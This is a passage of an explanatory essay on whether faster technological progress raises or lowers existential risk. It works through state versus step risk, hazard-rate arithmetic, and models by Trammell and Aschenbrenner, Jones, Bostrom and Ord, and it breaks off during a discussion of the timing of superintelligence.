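# Can Speeding Up Progress Reduce the Risk of Catastrophe?

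## Danger that grows with time and danger that comes with each step

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Philosophers and economists who study such catastrophes disagree about whether faster technological progress makes them more or less likely. Some argue that humanity is in a dangerous period with a safer one ahead, so faster progress lowers the total risk by shortening the dangerous period. Others argue that the danger comes from particular events, such as the first use of a new technology, so faster progress only brings the same risk forward.

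In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a set of economic models to argue that concern for long-term survival should typically be a reason to speed technology up. They note that people have called for slower development for the sake of survival since at least 1972, when the Club of Rome published *The Limits to Growth*, and they see the same thought in recent appeals for a pause in AI development.

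Nuclear weapons pose both kinds of danger. *World nuclear forces* (2026), a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that nine states held about 12,187 nuclear weapons at the start of 2026, with 2,100 to 2,200 of them on ballistic missiles at high alert. Every year, there is some chance that an accident or a crisis sets off such an arsenal, so two decades of exposure are about twice as dangerous as one. Eliminating the danger ten years earlier would avoid ten years of exposure.

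The danger in the first test of an untried device comes with the step itself. Before the first atomic bomb was exploded in the Trinity test of 16 July 1945, some scientists on the project considered whether the blast might set fire to the atmosphere. The physicist Hans Bethe, interviewed in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, recalled that the idea spooked his colleague Arthur Compton and that calculations by Emil Konopinski settled the question. Enrico Fermi took bets on the outcome as a joke. Physicists knew by then that ignition was impossible, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

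Suppose, though, that the calculations had left a real one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. All of that risk would have come from the detonation itself, so a test in 1944 or 1950 would have carried the same risk, unless physicists had used the extra years to learn more or to change the device.

### Hazard and survival

The arithmetic for both cases comes from how engineers study the lifetimes of components. The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of survival, meaning no catastrophe in that period, is e^(−H), a standard relation that IEEE's *Hazard Function* sets out for machine parts.

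Take a hazard rate of 1 percent a month that lasts for a year:

- cumulative hazard: 12 × 0.01 = 0.12
- probability of survival: e^(−0.12) ≈ 0.887
- probability of catastrophe: 1 − 0.887 ≈ 0.113, or about 11 percent

At 1 percent a month, the chance of catastrophe within a year is slightly below 12 percent, because each month's risk applies only if catastrophe has not already happened. When the cumulative hazard H is small, the difference is so slight that H can be read as a probability. But ten years at the same rate give an H of 1.2, which cannot be a probability, and the chance of catastrophe is about 70 percent.

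Over an unlimited future, any constant hazard rate, however small, adds up without limit. At 0.1 percent a year, the cumulative hazard reaches 10 after ten thousand years, and the probability of survival drops to about 1 in 22,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that humanity has some chance of never suffering a catastrophe only if the cumulative hazard over all future time is finite. The hazard rate must therefore fall toward zero fast enough to keep the total finite. For example, if the hazard is 0.12 in the first year and halves every year after that, the total over all time is 0.24, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 79 percent.

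### State risk and step risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished between living with a danger and passing through one in chapter 14 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The encyclopedia entry *State vs. step risk* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, credits him with the distinction but notes earlier mentions, such as in a 2013 piece by Nick Beckstead.

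State risk is danger that builds up with the time spent in a given condition. If its rate is h per year, then T years in that condition add h × T to the cumulative hazard. Step risk, which some writers call transition risk, is danger that comes with moving to a new condition. A step adds a fixed amount, k, whenever it happens. A society that spends T years in a risky condition and then takes one risky step faces

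H = hT + k

If h is 0.1 percent a year, the wait is 50 years and k, the risk from the step, is 0.05, then each source of danger contributes 0.05 and the total is 0.10. Cutting the wait to 25 years halves the state risk to 0.025 but leaves the risk from the step at 0.05. This sum assumes that k doesn't depend on how long people wait or how fast they work, and much of the dispute over speed is about whether that is true.

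According to the EA Forum entry, state risk gives people a reason, other things being equal, to end the dangerous condition as soon as they can, but step risk creates no presumption for or against delay. What people should do about a step risk depends on the particular danger.

Natural risks are the clearest state risks. An asteroid can hit the Earth whether or not anyone invents anything. Unless people learn to deflect asteroids, the chance that one of a given size hits by 2030 is higher than the chance by 2029, because 2030 includes another year. The same is true of supervolcanoes and exploding stars. Humans and other mammals have lived with these dangers for so long that researchers can estimate the rate of extinction from the record, which they can't do for the first use of a new device. In 2019, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the history of large natural catastrophes and the typical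 survival of mammal species to put the risk of human extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000 a year, a ceiling that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite. Even at that ceiling, the risk over a century is only about 1 in 8,700.

Human-made dangers do not all belong with the steps, however. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) puts nuclear war and climate change alongside asteroids as state risks. Nor does a state risk have to run at a constant rate. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that the danger of miscalculation is growing, and that New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. In the notation above, h for nuclear war has probably gone up. (A nuclear war would count toward existential risk only if it led to extinction or to a loss as complete and permanent,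 so h here is smaller than the yearly chance of war.)

The 2022 paper's example of a step is the creation of the first superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. In this account, total risk jumps at that moment and then levels off, because either the catastrophe has happened or the new system acts in humanity's interest and is powerful enough to prevent all other catastrophes. The claim that risk levels off is the weaker part. If the system were harmless but unable to remove other dangers, or still open to misuse, the step would lead into a new period of state risk.

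Nuclear technology brought a danger tied to a single step, then one that grew with time. Any danger from the Trinity test was over within moments, but the arsenals that followed have been dangerous for eight decades. Edward Teller saw the difference as early as October 1945, when he wrote to Fermi about the hydrogen bomb. He dismissed the fear of a burning atmosphere and said the danger lay in human behaviour. Biotechnology can carry both kinds of risk too. When a laboratory creates a new pathogen, that step carries a chance that the organism escapes. Once the knowledge has spread, somebody might use it in any given year. Stopping progress is then no longer perfectly safe, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress in the abstract of their December 2025 revision.

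It is impossible to tell from the yearly figures alone which kind of danger a society faces. A country that runs one risky experiment every year, with k at 0.01, has a cumulative hazard of 0.01 for each year. So does a country that runs no experiments but lives beside an arsenal, with h at 0.01. If all development stopped, the first country would become safe at once, but nothing would change for the second. The effect of a freeze therefore depends on how the real total divides between the two kinds of danger. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom judged the state risk of the world before advanced AI to be low relative to the step risk from AI.

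### The time of perils

Most arguments for speed start from the idea of a time of perils, a temporary period of high existential risk followed by lasting low risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner name the astronomer Carl Sagan as its most famous exponent, and the philosophers Derek Parfit and Toby Ord among those who emphasised its implications for people concerned with the long-term future. In the usual account, humanity has acquired the power to destroy itself, through nuclear weapons and perhaps engineered diseases and AI, before acquiring the wisdom to handle that power, and the danger will pass if humanity becomes wise enough.

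Writers differ on how low the later risk has to be. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who finds the arguments for the hypothesis unconvincing, describes fewer than 50 centuries of elevated risk, followed by a risk of less than 1 percent per century. A steady risk of 1 percent per century is very low by the standards of this debate, but it would still end in catastrophe eventually, after about 10,000 years on average. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's results about permanent survival require the risk to keep shrinking.

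In either version, leaving a dangerous period early reduces overall risk if the next period is less dangerous. The size of the reduction depends on how much less dangerous the next period is.

### Three meanings of "more risk"

Someone who says that faster progress increases risk may mean that the risk per year goes up, that humanity becomes more likely to suffer a catastrophe at some point, or that a catastrophe, if there is one, comes sooner. People on both sides switch between these claims, even though one can be true while another is false.

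Suppose a society must pass through a dangerous stage to reach lasting safety. At a slow pace this takes 40 years, with a hazard rate of 0.5 percent a year. At a fast pace it takes 20 years, but hurried people make more mistakes, which raises the hazard rate to 0.75 percent a year. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity the hazard afterwards is zero.

| Years from now | Chance of catastrophe by then, slow pace | Chance of catastrophe by then, fast pace |
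|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 7.2% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 13.9% |
| 30 | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| 40 and after | 18.1% | 13.9% |

The fast pace raises the annual risk by 50 percent during the transition, but it lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens from about 18 percent to about 14 percent. A government that looked only 20 years ahead would correctly conclude that the fast pace was more dangerous over that period. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the same tradeoff in an earlier model by Aschenbrenner, in which faster growth raises the annual risk but reduces the number of years at risk.

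Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in slides also titled *Existential Risk and Growth*, describe a possible "illusion of risky growth". In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, so faster progress can raise it for a while by bringing a more dangerous level sooner. People living through the change see the danger rise, even though the cumulative hazard over all time falls, or stays infinite if it was already infinite. The model has no step risk, so this result does not necessarily hold in a world that does.

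With a single dangerous step, a catastrophe can come sooner without becoming more likely. If k is 0.1, the chance of catastrophe is 9.5 percent whether the step happens in 10 years or in 30. Bostrom has compared invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a destructive one. In a comment on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader adds that faster growth means drawing the balls faster, so the same risk arrives earlier.

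If catastrophe comes 20 years sooner, everyone alive loses two decades of life they would otherwise have had, so someone who cares mainly about the near future may want to slow technology down even where this leaves the eventual odds unchanged. Concern for living people can also favour speeding technology up, because many of them will otherwise die in the coming decades and advanced technology might save them. *Superintelligence 27* lists this possibility among Bostrom's considerations.

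The difference between whether a catastrophe ever happens and how soon it happens matters most when no safe period lies ahead. A society that stops developing at a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year can expect to last about 1,000 years. If it develops further and settles permanently at 1 percent a year, it can expect to last about 100. The chance of an eventual catastrophe is 100 percent on both paths, so comparing only that chance would miss the loss of 900 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that acceleration can shorten a civilisation's life expectancy in this way when the hazard never falls to zero.

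## How moving faster shortens exposure

The fullest case for speed is in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, which went through several versions. Aschenbrenner wrote the first draft alone in September 2019, while at Columbia University. He modelled an economy that divides its workers and scientists between consumption, which raises the hazard rate, and safety, which lowers it. In his simulation, the hazard rate is about 0.1 percent a year today and keeps rising for a long time before falling toward zero, which gives humanity a 19.3 percent chance of permanent survival. He argued that halting growth would freeze the hazard rate at a high level, and a catastrophe would eventually follow.

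The graphs in the draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* cover 1,600 years. A commenter asked why, since people who discuss the danger from AI mostly talk about the next 20 to 100 years. Aschenbrenner had already named the long timescale as a reason for caution, because it makes the prediction hard to test.

Aschenbrenner published his 2020 version as a Global Priorities Institute working paper. That October he presented the argument to general readers in *Securing posterity* (2020), an essay in the magazine Works in Progress. He compared humanity to a ship on a stormy ocean. If the ship stays where it is, a big enough wave will eventually capsize it, so the crew should make for the shore as fast as they can.

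Philip Trammell, an economist who had mentored the project, then co-wrote the 2024 paper that replaced Aschenbrenner's. The paper opens with a model that includes no economy and no decisions about safety spending, and the case for speed in this model rests on exposure alone.

### Adding up hazard by level

In this simple model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use "level" to mean the whole state of a society's technology at one time. A level may include both a widespread ability to engineer pathogens and the ability to detect new diseases and make vaccines. A later level can be safer or riskier than the one before. Society moves forward through the levels and passes through each only once.

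The obvious way to find the cumulative hazard is to go through the calendar and add up the hazard year by year. But since society passes each level exactly once, one can also go through the levels and add up the hazard at each:

H = h₁T₁ + h₂T₂ + h₃T₃ + …

Here h₁ is the yearly hazard rate at level 1 and T₁ is the number of years spent there. Both methods give the same total, but the second makes the effect of speed easier to see because speed changes only the T's.

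If a dangerous stage has a hazard rate of 0.2 percent a year and lasts 100 years, it adds 0.2 to the cumulative hazard, and the chance of catastrophe is about 18 percent. If society gets through the same stage in 50 years, it adds 0.1, and the chance is about 9.5 percent. If the stage lasts only 25 years, the chance is about 4.9 percent.

When technology changes smoothly, the sum becomes an integral. Write A for the level of technology, h(A) for the hazard rate at that level and v(A) for the speed at which society moves through it, in levels per year. The time spent in a thin slice of levels, dA, is then dA/v(A), and

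H = ∫ h(A) / v(A) dA

The speed appears only in the denominator, so going faster at any level reduces what that level contributes and leaves the contributions of all other levels alone. The size of the reduction depends on where society saves the time. Suppose there are three dangerous stages, with perfect safety after them (the numbers are invented):

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Cumulative hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
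|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate per year | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.05% | | |
| Years at the original speed | 50 | 40 | 100 | 0.22 | 19.7% |
| Years if stage 2 goes twice as fast | 50 | 20 | 100 | 0.16 | 14.8% |
| Years if stage 3 goes twice as fast | 50 | 40 | 50 | 0.195 | 17.7% |

Saving 20 years in the most dangerous stage reduces risk more than saving 50 years in the least dangerous one. Each year saved at a given level lowers the cumulative hazard by the hazard rate at that level.

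### A leap of ten years

To estimate the effect, Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulated a richer model, in which a planner can give up consumption for safety. The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and its 75th year represents the present. Technology grows by 2 percent a year. They chose the other parameters so that today's hazard rate is about 0.1 percent a year, a much-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. The hazard rate keeps rising with technology for about 25 more years, then falls as a richer society spends more on safety. The chance of permanent survival from the present onward is about 65 percent, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 0.43.

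Now suppose that technology jumps ten years ahead overnight, a rise of about 22 percent, and then grows by 2 percent a year as before. From then on, the world follows the same path ten years early. The next ten years drop out of the sum and the rest stays as it was. Those ten years would have added

0.001 × ∫₀¹⁰ e^(0.02t) dt = 0.05 × (e^0.2 − 1) ≈ 0.011

to the cumulative hazard. Removing them multiplies the chance of survival by e^0.011, or about 1.011, so it rises by about 0.7 percentage points, from 65 percent to 65.7 percent.

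The gain is small because the ten years skipped carry a risk of only about 0.1 percent a year, or about 1 percent in total. Most of the remaining cumulative hazard of 0.43 comes from later years, and a leap brings those years closer without removing them. A leap of the same length 15 years from now, just before the peak, would remove about 0.015 of the hazard and raise the chance of survival by about one percentage point.

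Acceleration must last a long time to raise the chance of survival by much. If society passed through every future level of technology in half the time, with the same hazard rate at each, the cumulative hazard would fall by half and the chance of survival would rise from 65 to about 81 percent. But technology would have to advance twice as fast for as long as the danger remained significant, which in this simulation means centuries.

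The gain also depends on how dangerous the rest of the future is. Aschenbrenner's 2019 simulation had the same hazard rate today, but its 19.3 percent chance of survival implies a cumulative hazard of about 1.6. Skipping ten years of 0.1 percent annual risk would raise that chance by only about 0.2 percentage points, because in most cases a later catastrophe would undo the benefit. People who expect overwhelming dangers ahead therefore have less to gain from a short leap than people who are fairly hopeful.

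The leap would also make growth look misleadingly risky. The hazard rate would rise overnight from 0.1 to about 0.12 percent a year, and the total hazard over a longer period would look worse too. By any later date, the world that leapt has skipped ten years of the original path but has gone ten years further along it. It has accumulated more hazard as long as those extra years are more dangerous than the skipped ones. Its total becomes lower only once the hazard rate has passed its peak and fallen back to about where it was before the leap.

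In the model behind the Works in Progress essay, this took several hundred years. Aschenbrenner wrote that critics of growth would seem to be right throughout, and he worried that people who care mostly about their own safety might choose slower growth at the expense of later generations. If he is right, no government could check while in office whether the acceleration had worked, so it would have to trust the model.

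### Four ways to change speed

"Faster progress" can mean several different things, and even in this simple model they do not all reduce risk.

A society can get ahead of its usual technological path for a while and then fall back to it. For example, a burst of research might be followed by a slump, so that all later technology arrives on the original dates. The society then saves no time overall, but it spends some years at a higher level of technology than it otherwise would have. This raises the cumulative hazard if the higher level is more dangerous and lowers it if the higher level is safer. Five years at an annual hazard of 0.15 percent instead of 0.1 percent would add 0.0025 to the cumulative hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore call the effect of such a brief rise ambiguous.

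In a temporary acceleration, the society moves faster through some range of levels, then returns to its usual speed at each later level and keeps the lead it gained. The ten-year leap is the extreme case, in which the society spends no time at the skipped levels. A temporary acceleration always lowers the cumulative hazard over all time if that total is finite. If the total is infinite, it stays infinite, because the acceleration removes only a finite amount.

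A permanent acceleration speeds up every level from some point on. It also lowers the total hazard when that total is finite, and it can sometimes give a chance of permanent survival to a society that would otherwise have had none. Suppose the hazard rate at level A is 0.1/A per year, so that higher levels are safer. If technology grows in a straight line, A = 1 + t, the hazard rate after t years is 0.1/(1 + t). This rate shrinks so slowly that its total over all time is infinite. The chance of having survived is about 50 percent after 1,000 years and 25 percent after a million, and it keeps falling toward zero. If technology instead grows as A = (1 + t)², the hazard rate is 0.1/(1 + t)². The total over all time is then only 0.1, and the chance of permanent survival is about 90 percent. The speed has to keep increasing, because doubling the original speed would only halve the total hazard,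 and half of an infinite total is still infinite.

If a society stagnates permanently, its hazard rate never falls, and even a very low rate makes catastrophe certain in the long run. At 0.2 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe reaches 86 percent after a thousand years.

Returning the world to an earlier, safer state would not help for long. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may well have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs, the dirty industrialisation and the hazards of biotechnology again. If this happened often enough, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

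Survival can also become impossible if growth continues but slows too much. In the model with safety spending, suppose that technology eventually grows in proportion to tᵏ, where t is the number of years. Survival is possible only if k is above a threshold, which is 5 for the parameters in the simulation. At k = 5, technology would grow by 2 percent a year after 250 years and by 0.5 percent after 1,000, and its growth would keep slowing. Any constant percentage growth rate, however low, meets this condition because exponential growth eventually overtakes every power of t.

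These results about inevitable catastrophe concern permanent changes. A ten-year pause at a hazard rate of 0.1 percent adds only 0.01 to the cumulative hazard, about as much as the ten-year leap removes. In 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business executives on the latest revision of the paper, Web Smith criticised calls for pauses in general by arguing that freezing progress while danger exists guarantees eventual catastrophe. The model supports that claim for a permanent freeze but not for a pause with an end date.

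The December 2025 revision states its conclusion in terms of the growth rate that minimises risk. According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, this rate is typically positive and may easily be high, and below it society faces no tradeoff between consumption and safety. A passage quoted by 2PM adds that the rate may be finite when development itself creates danger, but remains above zero as long as there is any state risk. This rules out zero growth as the safest policy, but it does not establish that the world is growing too slowly today, since the present rate could be above or below the safest one.

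A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion of the 2020 essay, objected that stagnation might be better if the hazard rate is low today and a very high peak lies ahead. Suppose the hazard rate is now 0.01 percent a year and the dangerous period ahead would add 3 to the cumulative hazard. A society that stagnates can expect to last about 10,000 years but has no chance of permanent survival. A society that keeps advancing has a 95 percent chance of destroying itself, perhaps within a few centuries, and a 5 percent chance of lasting safety. Someone who counts only permanent survival should still prefer to advance, but someone who also values those 10,000 years could reasonably refuse. The objection concerns whether to enter the dangerous period at all, and in the model, a society that will enter it anyway is still safer going through it quickly.

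### What the argument assumes

Moving faster can lower the odds of catastrophe by shortening exposure only if the hazard rate eventually falls fast enough that its sum over all time is finite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that their simple model gives no reason to expect this. If technology has made the world more dangerous so far, they write, then people who speed it up are acting on a "blind hope" that the trend will reverse. They built their model with safety spending partly to give a reason to expect that reversal.

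Even without one, they can reply that if the sum is infinite, a catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed, so going faster cannot make it more likely. If the sum is finite, going faster helps. A person who doesn't know which is true can therefore favour speed without reducing the odds of permanent survival. In the Works in Progress essay, Aschenbrenner similarly advised people to act as if a long future were possible, because otherwise nothing they did would affect the outcome. This reasoning is sound for someone who cares only about permanent survival. But for anyone who also cares when a catastrophe comes, speed can do harm if the sum is infinite, because it can bring the catastrophe closer.

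The argument also requires all technologies to speed up together, so that society passes through the same levels in less time. If work on pathogens speeds up and work on vaccines does not, society arrives at combinations of technology that were not on the original path, with hazard rates of their own. Adding up the old levels then gives the wrong total. (The model leaves out natural dangers such as asteroids. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that counting technology's power to reduce these would only strengthen their case.)

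The argument also requires the hazard rate at each level to stay the same however long society takes to get there. This fails if people use the extra time to learn how to handle what is coming. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) adds such learning to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's accounting, in a model of an AI laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and research on more capable systems. When the laboratory shifts computing power from capability research to safety, it spends longer at each dangerous level but knows more about safety when it reaches the next one. In the main calibration, which relies on assumed hazard rates, the extra learning lowers the hazard more than five times as much as the longer exposure raises it. If safety research is only a tenth as productive, the exposure effect is larger, at 0.90 in the model's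 units compared with 0.56 for learning. Going faster reduces exposure in both cases, but whether that benefit outweighs the lost learning depends on how much researchers could have learned in the time saved.

Finally, moving faster shortens exposure to a danger only if that danger comes from being at a level, not from moving between levels. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, argues that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, completing them in five years instead of twenty means less time exposed to the risks. That is correct for dangers that persist between steps, such as the misuse of systems already in circulation. But if the steps themselves are dangerous, taking them faster doesn't remove that danger, because developers still have to take all ten.

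## Why rushing a single dangerous event does not make it safer

Suppose a society will introduce six new technologies, and each has a 2 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe when people first use it. The chance of surviving all six is 0.98⁶, or about 89 percent. If the society introduces one technology a year, the risk is 2 percent a year for six years. If it introduces one every ten years, the risk averages 0.2 percent a year for sixty years. The faster schedule has ten times the yearly risk for a tenth of the time, so the total risk is the same.

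When danger comes from being at a level of technology, a faster society spends less time there and the total falls. When it comes from the steps, a society that moves twice as fast takes twice as many steps a year. Its hazard rate at each level is k(A) × v(A), where k(A) is the risk per unit of technological advance at level A, and v(A) is the speed. Adding up the hazard by level then gives

H = ∫ k(A) v(A) / v(A) dA = ∫ k(A) dA

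and the speed cancels. The steps need not be equally dangerous for this to hold. Later technologies can be much riskier than earlier ones, as long as the risk of each one is the same whether people reach it quickly or slowly. (If haste makes people careless, it isn't.)

### Jones's game of Russian roulette

The best-known model of this kind comes from *Life and Growth* (Jones 2016), in which the economist Charles Jones considered how the theory of economic growth changes when new technologies can save or end lives as well as make people richer. He began with a theory of growth he called "Russian roulette", in which nearly all new ideas are beneficial but a few are deadly.

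In the 2013 version of *Life and Growth*, one person lives in each period and decides whether to do research. With probability π, the research causes a disaster that kills the person. Otherwise it succeeds and raises consumption by a fraction g. If the person does no research, consumption stays where it is and there is no danger. Research is worth the risk, approximately, when

g > v × π / (1 − π)

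where v is the value of a period of life, measured in multiples of what a person consumes in that period.

Whether research ever stops depends on how v changes as people get richer. Jones's parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is below 1, v stays constant, and research that is worth the risk once remains worth it. If γ is 1 or more, v rises with consumption. People then have more to lose and less to gain from each round of research, so they stop once they are rich enough.

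For example, suppose γ = 2 and v is 6 today. This is Jones's later estimate of v for the United States, where a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year. Suppose also that each successful round of research raises consumption by 2 percent and each attempt carries a 0.1 percent risk. Research should then stop when people are about three times as rich as today. Getting there takes about 55 rounds, which carry a total risk of about 5 percent whether they take 55 years or 550.

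In Jones's version, a disaster does not cause extinction, because a new person is born in the next period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply the model to existential catastrophe and point out that the speed of development before the stopping point does not affect cumulative risk. Jones thought the roulette model was too simple, because research can also make the world safer. When he added life-saving research, concern for safety could slow consumption growth, for instance from 4 percent a year to 1 percent, but no longer ended it.

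In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asked the same question about AI, namely when the gains are worth a risk of extinction. In the first of two models in the 2023 working paper, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. With γ = 1, the best choice is to use AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and has a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. With γ = 2, the best choice is 4.5 years, for a gain of 57 percent and a risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, it is best not to start using AI with either value of γ. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

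All the growth and all the risk in this model arrive at once, so its "years" measure how much AI a society uses rather than time. The model cannot represent a society using the same amount of AI sooner or later.

In Jones's second model, adopting AI carries a single risk of extinction, which society must decide whether to accept. With γ = 2, the largest acceptable risk is 4.9 percent if AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. It is only 7.1 percent even if AI makes consumption infinite, because people who already have so much gain little from having more. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk at 10 percent growth rises to 29 percent. Society can use these thresholds to decide whether to adopt AI, but they are not a reason to adopt it sooner.

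### Bostrom's urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares inventing to pulling balls out of a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing one so far by luck, not by careful policy. They can't put a ball back, and if there is a black ball and research continues, they will eventually draw it.

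The odds work differently in the urn and in Jones's model, but the dates of the draws don't affect the odds in either one. Jones's risk is the same in every round, as if the player spun the cylinder of the revolver before each pull. With one bullet in six chambers, the chance of surviving six pulls is about 33 percent. Drawing from an urn without replacement is like spinning the cylinder only once, before the first pull, so one of the six pulls is certain to be fatal. If an urn holds 100 balls and one is black, the chance of drawing the black ball is 10 percent within ten draws and 100 percent within a hundred.

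Many of Bostrom's examples are less like a single dangerous event than his urn metaphor suggests. He imagines a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The discovery itself hurts nobody. The danger begins when enough people know about it, and lasts until there is an affordable defence or the bombs become impossible to make. This is a state risk, so if a defence is possible, people have good reason to develop it quickly.

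An accident on first use is the closest match to a single pull of the trigger. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly starts converting the Earth into a hypothetical substance called strange matter. Physicists who analysed this possibility found the chance negligible, though Bostrom notes that their analysis could be wrong.

### Stopping, delaying and slowing

People who want to reduce the risk from new technology may try to stop development, delay it or spread it over more years. If each step carries a fixed risk, only stopping helps. The table below uses the six steps at 2 percent each. The last column adds a risk of 0.1 percent a year from other sources, which I assume ends once the sixth step is complete.

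| Choice | Chance of survival if waiting is safe | Chance of survival with 0.1% a year from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Take all six steps in 6 years | 88.6% | 88.1% |
| Wait 20 years, then take them in 6 years | 88.6% | 86.3% |
| Spread them over 60 years | 88.6% | 83.4% |
| Take three steps, then stop for good | 94.1% | falls toward zero |
| Stop now for good | 100% | falls toward zero |

If waiting is safe, stopping early avoids the remaining steps, but delaying or slowing down avoids none of them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same distinction. When all the danger comes from development, a complete halt is the safest path because society never reaches the later levels, whereas a society that slows down still reaches them all. An argument that a halt would reduce risk therefore doesn't show that slower growth would.

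If other sources pose even a small danger, delaying or slowing becomes worse than going fast, and stopping for good leads to eventual catastrophe.

Bostrom also considers a halt to all technology hardly realistic, because inventive activity would have to end almost everywhere in the world. If that did happen, he would count the permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, since humanity would lose most of what it could have become, though someone who worries only about extinction need not agree.

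Giving up particular technologies is more practical. Bostrom's example is laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that could make bomb material easier to produce. He doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear energy would make up for that. In the six-step example, permanently skipping one step raises the chance of survival from 88.6 to 90.4 percent, while postponing it by thirty years leaves it at 88.6 percent.

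### Moving all progress forward by a year

Even if speeding up progress leaves the total risk unchanged, getting the benefits sooner does not necessarily make it worthwhile. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Toby Ord imagines a burst of progress that permanently puts science, technology, the economy and moral norms a year ahead of where they would have been. Whether this is good depends on what eventually brings humanity to an end.

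Suppose, for illustration, that quality of life is 10 this year and rises by 1 every year, and that humanity has five years left.

| Year | Original path | A year ahead, same end date | A year ahead, end comes a year sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| 4 | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| 5 | 14 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 65 | 50 |

If an asteroid will hit on a fixed date, the burst of progress replaces a year at 10 with a year at 15. But if humanity ends soon after it invents some lethal technology, the burst also brings that invention forward. People then live through the same years as before, minus the first. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

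According to Ord, economists have tended to miss the problem because they often model progress as continuing forever, so there is always another, better year to bring forward. Others discount the future, so getting good things sooner can outweigh getting less of them. Ord finds that defence troubling because it gives little weight to the people who lose out at the end.

Ord doesn't conclude that advancing progress is bad, and his argument allows that progress may be better than stasis. His two cases are extremes, and he calls for models in which the end depends partly on the calendar and partly on progress. For example, he lists nuclear war among the endings that progress brings closer, but the danger from an existing arsenal also builds up with calendar time. Jumping past a year of that danger would avoid that year's chance of war, which might be worth more than the lost year.

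### How far the roulette comparison holds

The odds in Russian roulette are known and stay the same however long the player waits, but the risk of a new technology often reflects what people don't yet know, so waiting to learn more can reduce it. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's physicists had found a 1 percent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study would have settled whether it would. The physicists could then have gone ahead safely or cancelled the test, avoiding the 1 percent risk either way.

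This delay works only if somebody does the research, gets it right and has the power to cancel the event. Physicists can get it wrong, as American scientists did before the Castle Bravo test of 1954. They predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the explosion reached 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

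In other cases, people can lower the risk by making the technology itself safer. Jones acknowledges at the end of his AI paper that safety research may do this, and that it may then be best to wait until the risk can't be reduced further. Houlden extended Jones's work to include pauses, and an August 2025 correction to the results showed that pausing temporarily is best in some cases. Waiting without doing any safety work doesn't lower the risk, which is why delay has no value in Jones's original models.

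A roulette player can also end the risk by stopping, but an inventor who stops may find that somebody else continues. Bostrom suggests replacing the single hand in the urn with a crowd of prospectors seeking wealth and glory. In his example of a nuclear test that might ignite the atmosphere, the Manhattan Project's leaders would have wanted to wait ten years, but they might have tested anyway for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. Suppose ten groups can each take a dangerous step, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of deciding to go ahead. The chance that at least one does is about 65 percent. One group's restraint barely lowers that risk, although an agreement among all ten could lower it much more.

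Refusing to play Russian roulette is safe, but a society that refuses a new technology still faces its existing dangers. Surviving a round also leaves a player no safer than before, while a successful technology might cure diseases or protect people from other catastrophes. If it does protect them, adopting it sooner shortens their exposure to those other dangers, though adopting it is still just as risky.

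### Risky surgery for a fatal condition

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) rejects the roulette comparison for AI on these grounds. It compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. The patient could die on the operating table, but a successful operation would bring many years of better health. Without the operation, the daily risk of death is small but adds up, and the patient can expect to live only a few more months.

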